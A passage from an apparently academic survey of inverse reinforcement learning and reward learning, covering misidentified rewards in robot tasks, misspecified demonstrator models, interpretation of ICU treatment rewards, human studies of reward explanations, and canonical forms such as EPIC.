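| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 | 16.6 and 10.3 |

Test accuracy is the share of preferences between new runs that the learned reward predicted correctly. It was high, so the network had not simply memorized its training data. The learned reward also scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the policy search had worked and the problem was in the reward.

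More data of the same kind helped in some tasks but not others. Increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 0.06 to 0.60, but at scratching only from 0.00 to 0.01. A simulated running task was partly an exception, because the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when trained on 7,140 preferences or more. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

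The feeding error is the easiest to understand. The true reward includes a penalty for the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The network could see the *signed* gap, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. Suppose we count the gap as positive in front of the face and penalize each centimetre by 1:

| Position of the spoon | Penalty on distance | Penalty on signed gap |
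|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | +10 |

Nearly all the training runs approached from the front, where the two columns agree. The learned reward followed the signed gap, so the robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and sometimes past it, behind the person's head.

Tien and colleagues examined the learned rewards with *saliency maps*, which show how much the reward would change at each moment if each input changed slightly. For a linear reward, this rate of change is the weight, so a saliency map is the closest equivalent to a list of weights for a neural network. In the feeding task, the map showed a nearly constant push in one direction, whereas a correct reward would have reversed the push as soon as the spoon went behind the head.

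A reviewer might not have noticed the mistake. In front of the face, the push has the correct sign, because moving the spoon closer to the mouth is better. The mistake shows up only behind the head, and Tien and colleagues computed the maps from runs of the failed policy, which had already gone there. They also knew what the correct reward looked like. The maps explain the failure well, but the study doesn't show that anyone could have used them to predict it.

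In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. The map showed only a small reward for angular velocity, caused by a slight correlation in the training data, and a reviewer who ranked the inputs by weight might well have skipped it. But spinning took the velocity so far beyond its usual range that it dominated the total reward despite its small weight. The map also showed the reward increasing with one component of the gap to the target when it should have decreased, so a careful check of signs might have caught this failure.

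Leaving out the inputs that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the distance between spoon and mouth affects the true reward in that task. Choosing only relevant features therefore doesn't guarantee a correct reward. A list of relevant features may also be incomplete. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food, the learned reward put more weight on the position of the spoon. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time.

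Errors in the data can even make a learned reward seem closer to the true one. Tien and colleagues added noise to the feeding preferences and measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, ignoring differences in scale and shaping. On the training data, the noise reduced the distance from 0.165 to 0.136. On the states that the trained policies visited, it increased the distance from 0.130 to 0.164.

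These rewards were neural networks learned from simulated preferences, not lists of weights inferred from demonstrations, and no human reviewer judged them. A network can also go wrong in many more ways than four weights can, but the signed-gap error needs only one weight. If an analyst fits a linear reward to runs in which the spoon always approaches from the front, and labels the signed gap "distance from spoon to mouth", a penalty on it will look sensible.

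### Later evidence and remedies

*CriticHack* (2026) later found similar failures with reward models that score a robot's performance from camera images. The robots sometimes carried out the right action on the wrong object, such as opening the wrong drawer. These failures became more common during training, but so did successes, and the reward model still distinguished successes from failures overall. Checking the policy's success rate and the reward model's accuracy, as is standard, would not have revealed the problem.

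The accuracy was misleading because most of the failures were easy cases that the reward model correctly scored low, which raised the average and hid its mistakes on the wrong-object cases. *CriticHack* reports the effect in simulation with two reward models, using policies trained on the true reward for comparison, and on a physical robot.

Two other papers try to prevent the confusion by collecting better preferences. In one task designed by Chen and colleagues, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every good run ends with the agent standing still at the goal, calm water predicts success, and a learned reward may be high wherever the agent stands still.

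Chen and colleagues' method asks people about the runs whose ranking would give the network the most information, then ranks all the runs. It had the highest average return in five of six tasks, and in a task with lava it scored 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. They used only five random seeds per task and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

The other remedy, in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), is to ask people for the reason behind each preference. If every preferred box in the training data is both large and red, the learned reward may later score a small red box above a large blue one. A person who explains that size was the reason removes the ambiguity. The paper reports significantly less confusion than with existing methods. For the robot, someone could say that route A is better than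 a longer route because it takes less time. That would favour W1 over W3, which no number of extra routes at 1 metre per second could do.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

So far the robot has followed the noisy-choice model exactly, and the errors have come from the data or the features. If a demonstrator chooses differently from the model, the inferred weights can be wrong even when the data seem unambiguous.

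Suppose the robot's camera misses one of the two people on route A. Under W1, the robot values route A at −13 and chooses it over route B 73% of the time. An analyst who can see both people, and who knows from other routes that the weight on seconds is −1, will infer a weight on people of −1.5. The resulting list of weights fits these choices perfectly and has sensible signs and a sensible order, but the weight on people is half its true size.

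*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that when a demonstrator doesn't follow the assumed decision model, the model still implies a definite reward, but that reward may not be the demonstrator's own.

In an essay for the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give examples in which the wrong reward would sound reasonable. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an algorithm that assumes people know everything infers that the person wanted a walk. In another, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A reward function in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small mistakes elsewhere could bring its accuracy below 99%.

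In one simulation, a procrastinator called Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last one. The standard model assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second model allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the near future, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

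Demonstrators' behavior can also change during observation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for handling human mistakes assume that the person's policy stays fixed, which is wrong for someone still learning the task.

As *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to learn both the demonstrator's habits and the reward from the same data without further assumptions. For example, a robot that seeks a high total under W1 behaves exactly like one that seeks a *low* total under W1 with every sign reversed, so we can't tell them apart from their behaviour.

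### How much a small modelling error can cost

Every model of human behaviour is at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about this.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, summarize a mathematical analysis of which wrong models still give an acceptable reward. They count a reward as acceptable if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order. The assumption that demonstrators are perfectly optimal was highly sensitive to error, the Boltzmann model tolerated at least moderate errors, and the maximum-entropy model fell in between. None tolerated a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

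Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies identically and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that, for the standard models, even a tiny error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one.

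The proof uses shaping. For example, a robot might go straight to its goal or pass through a side room on the way. Whatever its reward, we can add 900 to the step into the side room and subtract 1,000 from the step out of it. At γ = 0.9, these changes cancel because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so a robot that discounts at 0.9 behaves the same with or without them. At γ = 0.95, they make the side room worth 50 less. An analyst who wrongly assumes 0.95 sees the same behaviour in both cases and infers the same reward, which can't be close to both possible true rewards. If the analyst had assumed 0.901, the changes would need to be 50 times larger to make the side room worth 50 less.

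Wrong dynamics cause similar trouble through S′-redistribution, as in the corridor example, while a wrong β only rescales the reward.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. A robot with weights of −0.01 on seconds and −0.03 on people takes route B 50.5% of the time. With both signs reversed, it takes route B 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred reward. Requiring weights of a reasonable size would not exclude such cases, because adding +5 on progress to both lists makes the weights large without changing any choice. The paper uses the same trick to prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can rule out near-total reversal.

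These results are worst cases. Under the paper's definition, a single bad pair of rewards makes a model count as unreliable, even if nearly all other pairs cause no trouble. According to the paper, restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the negative results. Limiting rewards to a short list of features is one such restriction. It allows little reward shaping, but it helps only if those features can also express the true reward.

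Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they begin with a negative result of their own. For any data set in a task with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The demonstrator's probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the data, which they argue is unlikely in practice.

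Their main result is a bound on the average error. Let θ be the true weights and θ̃ the inferred ones. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves as the weights change. If c is above zero, as the bound requires, halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people should lead to better rewards.

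This condition is a serious limitation for weight lists like the robot's. Curvature is zero along a null direction, so when metres and seconds are collinear, c is zero and there is no bound. W1 and W3 differ in this direction. Strictly, the condition applies to each choice separately, but averaging over the data would not help much. In the earlier example, where an extra metre took either 0.9 or 1.1 seconds, the average curvature in the flattest direction is about 0.001, so 2/c would be about 2,000.

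Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single best reward, because they regard ambiguity as a separate question. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* objects that this assumption fails in most real cases. It also objects to measuring error by the distance between weights, since two lists of tiny weights can be close together yet rank policies in opposite orders.

The bounds for particular human biases are also loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound on the divergence for short-sighted demonstrators is 80. A model that gave each action a probability of 25% would never have a divergence above 1.4. The bound shows that the error shrinks as the discount factors get closer, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the error's size.

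The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than the bounds. The error in the inferred reward consistently fell as the assumed model moved closer to the demonstrator's behaviour. In small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, cared too much about the near future or were still learning. They also recorded 10 people playing the landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them.

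Each experiment inferred only one unknown number, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad, so there was no second weight to absorb an error and no trade-off to get wrong. The results are good evidence that a slightly wrong model need not be disastrous when the data determine the answer, but we can conclude little from them about a list of four correlated weights.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has a hopeful result for demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about their objective. It proves that the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own mistaken reward, apart from estimation error. The proof assumes that a reward close to the true one fully explains the behaviour. That is reasonable for a robot whose weights are slightly off, but much less so for Alice, who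 behaved for the first six days like someone who doesn't care about the task at all.

Hong and colleagues warn that someone could rely on their bound when its conditions don't hold and infer a badly wrong reward without knowing it. An analyst with a linear reward can partly guard against this by checking for null directions. If the check finds one, the bound doesn't apply, however accurate the model of the demonstrator is.

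## What happened when people read learned rewards

When a patient on a ventilator begins to recover, clinicians must decide when to remove the ventilator and how much sedation to give until then. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) used IRL to infer clinicians' goals in these decisions. They recovered seven weights from hospital records and concluded that clinicians pay more attention to physiological stability, such as heart rate and breathing rate, than to oxygenation. They also published their reward formula, so we can check how much this conclusion depends on shaping and normalization.

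### Seven weights from intensive care

The records cover 707 admissions to a Boston hospital in which patients received the sedative propofol. Each step lasts 10 minutes. The clinician chooses whether the ventilator is on or off and picks one of four sedation levels. The reward for a step has two parts, and the first concerns vital signs:

C₁ × Σ [σ(v − v_min) − σ(v − v_max) + ½] − C₂ × max(0, |v′ − v|/v − 0.2)

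Here v is the patient's breathing rate, heart rate or blood pH, v′ is its value one step later, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A heart rate well inside its normal range gives a reward of about 1.5C₁, and one well outside it gives about 0.5C₁. The C₂ term penalizes changes of more than 20% in a single step.

The other part depends on the ventilator:

| Ventilator during the step | Reward |
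|---|---|
| Comes off | C₃ − C₅n |
| Stays off | C₄ − C₅n |
| Stays on | C₆ |
| Goes back on | −C₇ |

The number n counts how many of three oxygenation measures are outside their safe range.

Yu and colleagues restricted every weight to between 0 and 1 and rescaled the weights to sum to one after each update. The analysts therefore fixed the signs, and the records could affect only the sizes. The fitted weights for C₁ to C₇ were 0.26, 0.06, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.02. Yu and colleagues compared these with equal weights of 1/7, or about 0.14. They took the large weights on C₁ and C₆ to mean that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and the cost of each additional hour on the ventilator, and they took the smaller weights to mean lower priorities.

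On 141 test admissions, the learned weights correctly predicted 53.9% of the combined ventilator and sedation decisions. Equal weights predicted 53.5%, a difference of about 600 steps out of 150,000. Three random sets of weights predicted only 14% to 24%, so the weights matter, but two very different sets fit almost equally well. Yu and colleagues were surprised that the weights differed so much.

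The learned weights matched 99.7% of the ventilator decisions, but a rule that never changed whether a patient was on the ventilator could do about as well. The test admissions average about 1,060 steps each, so if most patients went on the ventilator once and came off once, that rule would be right about 99.8% of the time.

The sedation results also make it harder to read the list as a statement of good practice. The learned weights predicted 63.4% of sedation decisions for patients who needed the ventilator more than once, but only 44.5% for patients who came off it successfully at the first attempt, the only group Yu and colleagues treat as examples of expert care.

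They ran the fit twice, first with every weight starting at zero and then with every weight starting at 1/7. The second run began with a better fit. They plotted how the fit improved in both runs but published only one final list of weights, so readers can't tell whether the two runs ended with similar weights. Their method was Bayesian, so it could also have produced a range for each weight.

### Shaping the ventilator weights

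Ventilator status is part of the patient's state, so it can carry a potential. The following derivation is not in the paper. Suppose every state with the ventilator off has a potential of k and every state with it on has a potential of 0. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then:

| Ventilator during the step | Shaping term | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Comes off | γk | C₃ rises by γk |
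| Stays off | −(1 − γ)k | C₄ falls by (1 − γ)k |
| Stays on | 0 | None |
| Goes back on | −k | C₇ rises by k |

The reward now includes a bonus when the ventilator comes off, a small penalty for each step it stays off, and a deduction that takes back the bonus if it goes back on. These terms cancel, so they change neither the best treatments nor the choice probabilities in Yu and colleagues' noise model. Therefore, no number of hospital records could determine C₃, C₄ and C₇ separately.

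These weights instead depend partly on the rule that they must sum to one. The shaping raises the sum by 2γk, and dividing by the new sum shrinks all seven weights. Yu and colleagues don't report γ, so this example assumes it is 0.9 and sets k to 1. The sum rises from 1 to 2.8, and dividing by 2.8 gives the last column below.

| Weight | Learned | Shaped, sum unchanged | Shaped with k = 1, then divided by 2.8 |
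|---|---|---|---|
| C₁, vital signs in range | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| C₂, sharp changes | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| C₃, coming off | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| C₄, staying off | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| C₅, poor oxygenation while off | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| C₆, staying on | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| C₇, going back on | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

All three lists lead to the same treatment recommendations. But a reader of the last one would conclude that doctors care mostly about getting patients off the ventilator and keeping them off, and much less about stable vital signs. Dividing by 2.8 makes the choices noisier, but a higher β would offset that.

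The middle column doesn't even need that adjustment. It uses a potential of 1.2 with the ventilator off and 1.08 with it on. Whenever the "on" potential is γ times the "off" potential, C₃ and the sum stay the same, while C₄ and C₆ fall and C₇ rises (or the reverse). So even with the sum fixed at one and β known, the data don't determine the weights along one direction.

The cancellation could fail at the end of a record, because a patient who leaves hospital with the ventilator off still has a potential of k. Yu and colleagues define the return as an infinite sum, and their update rule adds a discounted future value after every step, including discharge, so the cancellation is exact under their definition. In practice, they computed the long-run values in rounds, each extending one step further ahead, and saw little change after about 40. At that point the error is at most γ⁴⁰k, which is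 about 1.5% of k at γ = 0.9. If the software instead stopped counting at discharge, the shaping would add a bonus for leaving without a ventilator. The lists could then recommend different treatments shortly before discharge, and the differences would start earlier the closer γ is to 1.

### Which conclusions survive

The claim that going back on the ventilator has a low priority is unsupported, because C₇ can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.25 without changing the fit or the sum. The claim about C₆ is weaker than it looks, because C₆ drops from the largest weight to the fourth largest in the middle column, though it stays above 1/7.

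Shaping by ventilator status can't change the ratios between C₁, C₂ and C₅. In all three lists, the penalty for a heart rate outside its range is a little over three times the penalty for an oxygenation measure outside its range. The weights therefore favour stability over oxygenation, as Yu and colleagues concluded. But equal weights, which treat the two alike, predicted nearly as many decisions, so the evidence for that ratio is weak.

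Their conclusion about oxygenation relies more on a separate analysis, which ranked patient measurements by their importance in the learned policies. Age, heart rate and breathing rate came top. But the policy with equal weights, which nobody had fitted to doctors' decisions, had the same top three, and age isn't in the reward. The ranking probably reflects which measurements help predict a patient's future reward, so it's weak evidence about what doctors want.

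The formula may also have caused part of the result. If pH enters in its usual units, a fall from 7.4 to 7.1, which is severe acidosis, changes the bracket by less than 0.08, while a heart rate 10 beats above its limit changes it by about 1. "Physiological stability" would then mostly measure heart rate and breathing rate, however important doctors consider pH.

The sign of C₆ is a more basic problem. Yu and colleagues call it a cost, but their printed formula adds it, so the reward is 0.28 for each step on the ventilator and 0.12 for each step off it. At γ = 0.9, ignoring vital signs and oxygenation, leaving the ventilator on for good is worth 0.28/(1 − 0.9) = 2.8, while taking it off for good is worth 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.12/(1 − 0.9) = 1.26. Under the printed formula, keeping patients on the ventilator indefinitely is therefore worth more, and shaping can't affect this comparison.

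The plus sign may be a misprint. If the software subtracted C₆, calling it a cost is correct, and the table's last column is unaffected. The middle column would change, but C₇ could still rise to 0.14 with the same sum. Slight evidence suggests that the software used the plus sign. All three random lists, which matched only 35% to 46% of ventilator decisions, give more weight to staying off than to staying on, while neither successful list does, but five lists are too few to settle the question.

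### A clinician reviews a reward

In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez tried to remove shaping before asking a clinician to judge the reward. They studied how doctors treat dangerously low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their data came from 16,502 intensive-care patients in the same database Yu and colleagues used.

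They separated the shaping with a version of adversarial IRL that works from records alone. To make the remaining state-only part, g, readable, they gave it five measurements chosen with clinicians: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate. The method learned where to divide each measurement into low, medium and high, and gave a reward to each of the 243 possible combinations. An L1 penalty left about 73 with rewards noticeably different from zero. The readable version matched fewer treatment decisions than an unrestricted version did (64% versus 71%).

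A practising intensivist then reviewed the ranges and rewards. He agreed with the upper range for blood pressure and the cut-off for low urine output. The lowest blood pressure range, around 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it could make sense because a doctor might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. The other ranges differed from his own. He suggested that their signals might be weaker because fluids and vasopressors mainly target blood pressure and urine output.

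He also agreed with the overall pattern of higher rewards for higher blood pressure and urine output. The effects of heart rate, lactate and creatinine matched his idea of better health. He objected to some intermediate rewards because they penalized creatinine more than blood pressure, even though these treatments can do little about creatinine. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that such inconsistencies might arise because the learned reward only approximately reproduces the doctors' behaviour.

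Their repeated runs support his objection. The combinations with extreme rewards were similar from run to run, but the order of the intermediate ones varied. So the fit didn't reliably determine the part he doubted, although the analysts could have found this instability without him.

His approval is harder to interpret. He was one reviewer, he saw only the readable reward, and he had no deliberately wrong reward to compare it with. He also found medical explanations for some of the results that surprised him. Because a wrong reward can easily look sensible, his approval shows mainly that the reward contains no obvious medical mistake.

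Removing the shaping term doesn't guarantee that g is the doctors' true reward either. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez point out that doctors try to keep vasopressor doses low to avoid drug-induced shock. A reward that depends only on the five measurements can't penalize a high dose directly, so it can capture that motive only indirectly, if at all. They also acknowledge that other readable rewards might explain the same decisions, such as one that adds 1 to every reward. But adding 1 can change which decisions are best if treatment affects how long the reward continues.

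Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) also interpreted learned rewards in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*. They grouped patients' conditions into 200 clusters, inferred a reward for each cluster rather than a weight for each feature, and compared the 25 best clusters with the 25 worst. They then removed the half of the treatment records that deviated most from the learned consensus and refitted the reward.

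Some of the differences made obvious medical sense. Among patients with low blood pressure, lactate averaged 1.95 in the best clusters and 4.53 in the worst. But mean blood pressure was 69 in the best clusters and 75 in the worst, which seems backwards for these patients. Blood pressure in the worst clusters had a standard deviation of 41, so the average probably combines very low and very high pressures.

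Bovenzi and colleagues recognize that many rewards can produce the same policy, but argue that their two fits must be genuinely different because the recommended treatments changed. That is correct, but it doesn't show that every change in a cluster's reward is meaningful. They also conclude that Black patients with low blood pressure would benefit more than White patients from the consensus treatment, where "benefit" means a gain in the inferred reward. The removed records had no detectable association with death in hospital, so the link between this reward and patients' health is still uncertain.

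### Experiments with readers

None of these medical studies tested whether readers understood the reward. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed a way to test this for linear rewards. They divided explanations into two kinds. *Feature-space* explanations show the full list of weights, a subset of it, or abstractions that combine several features into one. *Policy-space* explanations show behaviour, such as the best and worst routes, selected important moments, or how much each part of the reward contributes to the value of an action.

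They also proposed four tests of understanding. Readers describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick out its features and rank them by weight, choose between routes, and demonstrate the best route. The score for features is the number the reader chose correctly, divided by the number in either the reader's answer or the robot's list. The score for weights is calculated the same way from the reader's pairwise rankings.

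A reader who gives an equivalent reward can get a low score. Suppose the delivery robot's software contains W2 = (−3, +2, −3, +5), and a reader answers with W1 = (0, −1, −3, 0). W2 has four features and six pairwise rankings, for 10 possible points. The reader names two features and ranks one pair, seconds above people, and so scores 3. But this reader would correctly predict the robot's preference between any two routes in the data. Someone who memorized W2 would score 10 and might still believe that the robot likes delay.

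In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of reward explanations, using rewards with different numbers of features. People understood rewards with more features less well and reported a higher workload. Showing the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, though complete or nearly complete information increased the workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than everything except direct information. With complex rewards, they also reduced the workload and people rated them more highly.

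This is good evidence that people can learn a list of weights from a display, and that long lists are tiring. The experiment didn't test whether people could recognize a list as one of many equivalent ones. Abstractions may reduce this ambiguity as well as shorten the list. For example, combining the delivery robot's metres and seconds into a single feature removes the ambiguity, because that feature's weight is −1 under both W1 and W2.

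*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, describes another study in which Sanneman and Shah looked for common factors behind measures of agreement between people's goals and an agent's reward. They found two, which they called feature alignment and policy alignment. This fits the theory well, since two rewards can produce the same behaviour while weighting features differently.

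Displays that break down the value of an action have had mixed results. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared such breakdowns with videos of an agent's behaviour. In both test environments, participants with breakdowns were right more often about which parts of the reward mattered more to the agent. Adding videos to the breakdowns didn't improve the overall results. Participants with breakdowns weren't noticeably more satisfied with their explanations, so a reader's satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy.

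For the delivery robot, a breakdown could reveal some shaping that a list of weights hides:

| Contribution under W2 | Metres | Seconds | People | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −30 | +20 | −6 | +50 | 34 |
| Route B | −42 | +28 | 0 | +50 | 36 |

Progress contributes the most to both routes, but equally, so a reader can see that it doesn't affect the choice. The breakdown is less helpful for metres and seconds. A reader would have to add the two columns to notice that together they penalize route B by 4 more than route A, and the +28 still looks like a reward for delay.

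Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested similar breakdowns, shown as bars, with 124 people watching an agent play a simple strategy game. Some participants also saw saliency maps, and some saw no explanation. Only those who saw both bars and maps understood the agent significantly better than those who saw no explanation. But the combination required disproportionate mental effort, and in some situations this group predicted the agent's next action worse than everyone else.

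### Asking people about one feature

Merker and colleagues used an explanation to collect new demonstrations that could repair a learned reward, rather than to have people judge the reward. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. They knew that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and people.

Each participant tried three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first performed the movement it rated best, which the researchers called a rollout. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop. The researchers chose this feature themselves, so the explanation was always correct.

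| Condition | Average change in normalized reward | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 5 |
| Named feature | +0.021 | 5 |

The change measures how much better or worse the robot's chosen movements became after it learned from the new demonstrations. Only the named feature helped on average, and the difference was statistically significant. After watching a rollout, people often misidentified the feature that the robot had failed to learn. Watching behaviour is therefore not a reliable substitute for information about features, even when people know all the relevant features in advance.

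But most of the advantage came from how the algorithm used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the algorithm treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature. Without this adjustment, the average change in the named-feature condition was −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When all three conditions used the adjustment, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation justified the adjustment, but it's less clear that it made the demonstrations much better.

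The adjustment gives each feature its own β, which represents how carefully the demonstrator attended to that feature. This makes weights harder to interpret than a single β does, because even the ratios between them become uncertain. A small fitted weight on the laptop might mean that the person doesn't mind being near it or that they were concentrating on the mug, and asking them is one of the few ways to find out which.

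Even a named feature can be ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer to it than before, while others kept as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest showing pictures of the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

Canonicalizing a learned reward means rewriting it as a single standard representative of all the rewards equivalent to it. This plausibly improves expert review, but no experiment appears to have tested that by giving reviewers the same learned reward in both raw and canonicalized form and comparing their judgments.

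The closest experiment is probably in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), where practitioners chose between reward functions. They saw the functions alone, with an alignment score for each, or with both the score and a visualization. They took an average of 661 seconds with the functions alone, 334 with the score and 393 with both, but the paper doesn't treat these differences as statistically significant. Most participants (73%) preferred having both, and a common complaint was that the score alone was not enough. However, three participants chose perfectly from the functions alone, and did so faster than with the extra help. Every condition included the original reward functions, so the experiment tested whether extra information helps people choose a reward, not whether rewriting the reward does.

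## Canonical forms of equivalent rewards

Suppose one researcher publishes W1 for the delivery robot and another publishes W1 with −5 on progress. A reader would see a disagreement where there is none, because the lists differ only by shaping. Canonicalization prevents this. A canonicalization is a function c that takes a reward, returns a reward and meets two conditions:

- If R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, then c(R₁) = c(R₂).
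- c(R) is equivalent to R.

Turning every reward into zero would give equivalent rewards the same output but lose the information about the robot's behaviour. If a function left every reward unchanged, it would keep that information, but the two researchers' lists would still differ. A function that gives equivalent rewards the same output and preserves the behaviour also gives different outputs to rewards that aren't equivalent, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

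Rescaling wouldn't make the two researchers' lists match, because dividing a list by its length or its sum fixes only its overall size. Simplifying a list, on the other hand, may change the reward. If an analyst drops the −1 on seconds from W1 because it is the smaller weight, the list is shorter, but a robot using it would wait forever to avoid one close pass.

The definition of a canonical form also depends on which rewards count as equivalent, and in which environments. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) treats two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order in one given environment. This happens exactly when the rewards differ by some combination of shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. *STARC* removes the shaping and redistribution with a linear function, then removes the scale by division. Earlier methods aim at equivalence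 in every environment and remove only shaping and scale.

### EPIC subtracts average rewards

Researchers used to judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching the result. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that this can hide an error. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A, and the mistake appears only when A becomes unavailable. Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), measures the distance between two rewards directly.

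EPIC begins by choosing a probability distribution over states and another over actions. Let S and S′ be two states drawn independently from the state distribution, and let A be an action drawn from the action distribution. The *canonically shaped reward* is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The first average inside the brackets is over steps that leave s′, the second is over steps that leave s, and the third is over steps between any two states.

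To see why this removes shaping, suppose somebody has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every step, and write Φ̄ for the average potential. Each term then changes as follows:

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S′) | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γR(S, A, S′) | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The changes add up to zero for any Φ. The average over steps leaving s contains −Φ(s), so subtracting it cancels the −Φ(s) that shaping added. The average over steps leaving s′ cancels the Φ(s′) term.

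EPIC then compares the canonical rewards over a sample of steps, drawn from what Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of values, the *Pearson distance* is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation subtracts each variable's average and divides by its standard deviation, so adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

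### Two rewards with one canonical table

Suppose a robot carries parcels from an office to a lab and never stops working. Each second it can stay where it is or move to the other room. It earns a reward of 4 for each delivery and nothing for any other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Its twin has the same reward plus shaping, with a potential of 0 in the office and −10 in the lab. The shaping adds 0.9 × (−10) = −9 to a delivery, 10 to the trip back, and −9 + 10 = 1 to waiting in the lab.

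| Step | Original | Shaped twin | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office to office | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Office to lab | 4 | −5 | 1.1 |
| Lab to office | 0 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Lab to lab | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |

The twin seems to penalize deliveries and strongly reward coming back empty. Across the four steps, the two rewards have a correlation of −0.69 and a Pearson distance of 0.92, so they would look nearly opposite in a direct comparison.

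For the canonical form, let both rooms be equally likely. In the original, steps from the office earn 2 on average, steps from the lab earn 0, and the overall average is 1. The canonical value of a delivery is therefore 4 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. In the twin, the three averages are −2.5, 5.5 and 1.5, so the canonical value is −5 + 0.9 × 5.5 + 2.5 − 0.9 × 1.5, which is also 1.1. The other three steps also have matching canonical values, so the distance falls to 0.

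The original reward has one nonzero number, and the canonical form has four. The trip back to the office earns credit only because it makes another delivery possible, but a reader of the canonical form might think the robot values the trip almost as much as the delivery.

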